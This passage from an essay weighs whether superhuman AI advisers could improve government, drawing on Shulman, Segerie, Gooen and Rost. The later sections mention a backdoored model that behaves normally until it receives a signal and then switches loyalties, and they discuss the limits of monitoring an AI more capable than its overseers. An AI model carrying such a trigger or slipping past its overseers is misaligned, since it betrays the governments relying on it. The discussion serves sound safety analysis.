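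All this depends on people being able to check that the AI is honest, which Shulman calls a potentially "absolutely critical linchpin". He suggests that rival parties could each train an AI to make accurate predictions and examine what it believes. If the AIs then gave the same answers, each side would have better reason to trust them.

The vaccine example is a favourable case, because President Trump already wanted a vaccine before the election. Shulman is less hopeful about reforms that would limit leaders' power. He suggests holding elections more often when technology is changing very fast, but says that such changes face "great inertia and resistance". An AI can evidently do more to help leaders get a result they want than to help citizens limit their leaders' power. The refit falls in between, since a prime minister would like healthier schools but may not want to spend much effort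 on them.

Segerie (2026), who runs a think tank that warns policymakers about catastrophic risks from AI, is much more pessimistic. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that governments and companies already know of many useful precautions but don't take them, and that "we can automate the research, but not the consensus." One such precaution is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have long recommended this, and the American government's AI plan mentioned it, but it still isn't compulsory.

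His main reason is that persuasion takes repetition. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that one meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. He also observes that warnings from forecasters with good records have had little effect.

Segerie acknowledges that he wants people to fund the kind of work his organization does. His evidence also comes from a subject on which prominent experts disagree and a rich industry opposes regulation. An AI could hold the repeated conversations with every policymaker at almost no cost. But Segerie says he often ignores a problem until he hears about it from an independent source, and conversations with one AI all come from the same source, so repeating them might not convince policymakers.

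A professional policy advocate who replied to Segerie raised a different difficulty. American politicians want money and votes, so changing their beliefs may achieve little if neither donors nor the public agree. Compensation might help in that case, but more explanation wouldn't.

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Gooen (2024) proposes that AI advise leaders and monitor them for misconduct, so that an organization could become, for instance, 99.99% reliable at avoiding corruption and lies. He does not want to replace top executives with AI any time soon. One reader replied that internal politics already leads organizations to ignore simple improvements, such as attaching probabilities to forecasts. Gooen agreed that outside pressure seems critical, but doubted that such techniques would add much at the best-run companies.

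Another reader was developing a similar tool and had offered it to executives as a way to "align" the managers below them. Few were excited. One start-up's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that even people who would gain control from such a tool may not be eager to buy it.

### Going around the organizations

The pessimist's first premise, that advice has an effect only if organizations carry it out, has exceptions. An AI could tell every head teacher which windows to open and which portable air filter to buy. Many head teachers could follow this advice without asking a ministry, and their pupils would get part of the refit's benefit within weeks.

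A government could also bypass its organizations by letting an AI decide. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for handing many consequential decisions to AIs, because they should decide much better than people. Shulman expects competition to push companies in this direction. He thinks that if the law reserved certain decisions for humans, people would approve whatever their AI advisers proposed, much as politicians now sign memos written by their staff. Pressure to drop the requirement would then grow. Competitive pressure is weaker in government, because a building ministry that decides badly keeps its powers, whereas a company may go bankrupt.

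The pessimist can reply that bypassing an organization usually requires the consent of other organizations. A legislature would have to transfer the old agencies' powers, and the agencies would resist. The replacement would then have its own budget and jurisdiction to protect. A workaround may also be temporary, as Robert Gates's was for armoured vehicles. An agency run mostly by AI might be less protective of itself, but it would still need people to change the air filters in thousands of classrooms every year.

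The first premise therefore fails for advice that individuals can follow on their own, but it mostly holds for advice that needs legal force or years of coordinated work.

### What the filters protect

Some of Gooen's readers thought the obstacles were useful. One noted that policymakers need thousands of officials to carry out their orders, which probably makes the policymakers more accountable and stops some horrible ideas. Gooen doubted this because, in his experience, small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones. But he stressed that he wanted AI to assist officials, not dismantle institutions.

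Shulman takes the danger seriously too. Soldiers and police can refuse to join a coup, and a government that replaced them with AI would lose that protection. He therefore wants such AIs to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, under rules that need broad political support. Such refusals would be a new filter. His vaccine example helps explain why it is needed, since an AI that can tell a president which official to replace to speed up a vaccine could give equally useful advice to a president who wanted to rig an election.

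Having to give reasons also protects good policies after a government adopts them. Segerie warns that a recommendation is brittle if people adopt it without understanding the reasons for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. A minister who had approved the refit on the AI's word alone might switch off the fans in the first cold winter.

Suppose a correct recommendation brings 1 unit of benefit, a wrong one does L units of harm, and a filter blocks half of the correct recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, then over 100 recommendations the filter blocks 47.5 units of benefit and 4.5L units of harm, so it is worth keeping if a mistake does more than about 10.6 units of harm. If the adviser is right 99.9% of the time, that threshold rises to 555 units. A government with a superhuman adviser should therefore drop many of its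 checks on ordinary decisions but keep them where a mistake could be disastrous.

Officials don't know how far they can trust their adviser. One that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting its first 20 recommendations right, so a short perfect record is weak evidence of greater reliability. A perfect record over 50 recommendations would be stronger evidence, since the chance falls to 8%, but the results of 50 large policies might take decades to appear. Shulman also warns that someone could train a model to behave normally until it received a particular signal and then change its loyalties. Even a long record might not reveal such training.

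In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that institutions depend on those who govern and those they govern having roughly similar minds. Legislatures can delegate work to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. An AI far more capable than its overseers would undermine all three abilities at once. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together let through only 0.1%, but if all three miss the same errors because nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, 10% get through.

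Rost is writing about an AI with binding authority, so the argument applies less to an adviser whose advice officials can reject, though the difference shrinks if officials approve everything it recommends. One of Gooen's critics also feared that corrupt officials would hide behind an apparently fair algorithm. Gooen replied that people are often black boxes too, and that he would trust a decision recommended by both people and AI more than one recommended by either alone. Joint recommendations do seem more trustworthy, as long as the people reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer.

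A government can't remove its filters only for good advice, because it needs them to find out which advice is good. It could instead choose which filters to keep based on how bad a mistake would be and whether it could be reversed. A mistaken school refit would waste money and close some classrooms, but the government could stop it halfway, so it could skip most of the meetings between ministries and keep the trial in twenty schools. If the same AI recommended abolishing the building inspectorate, the government should be much slower to agree, because it would lose the people most likely to notice that the advice was wrong.
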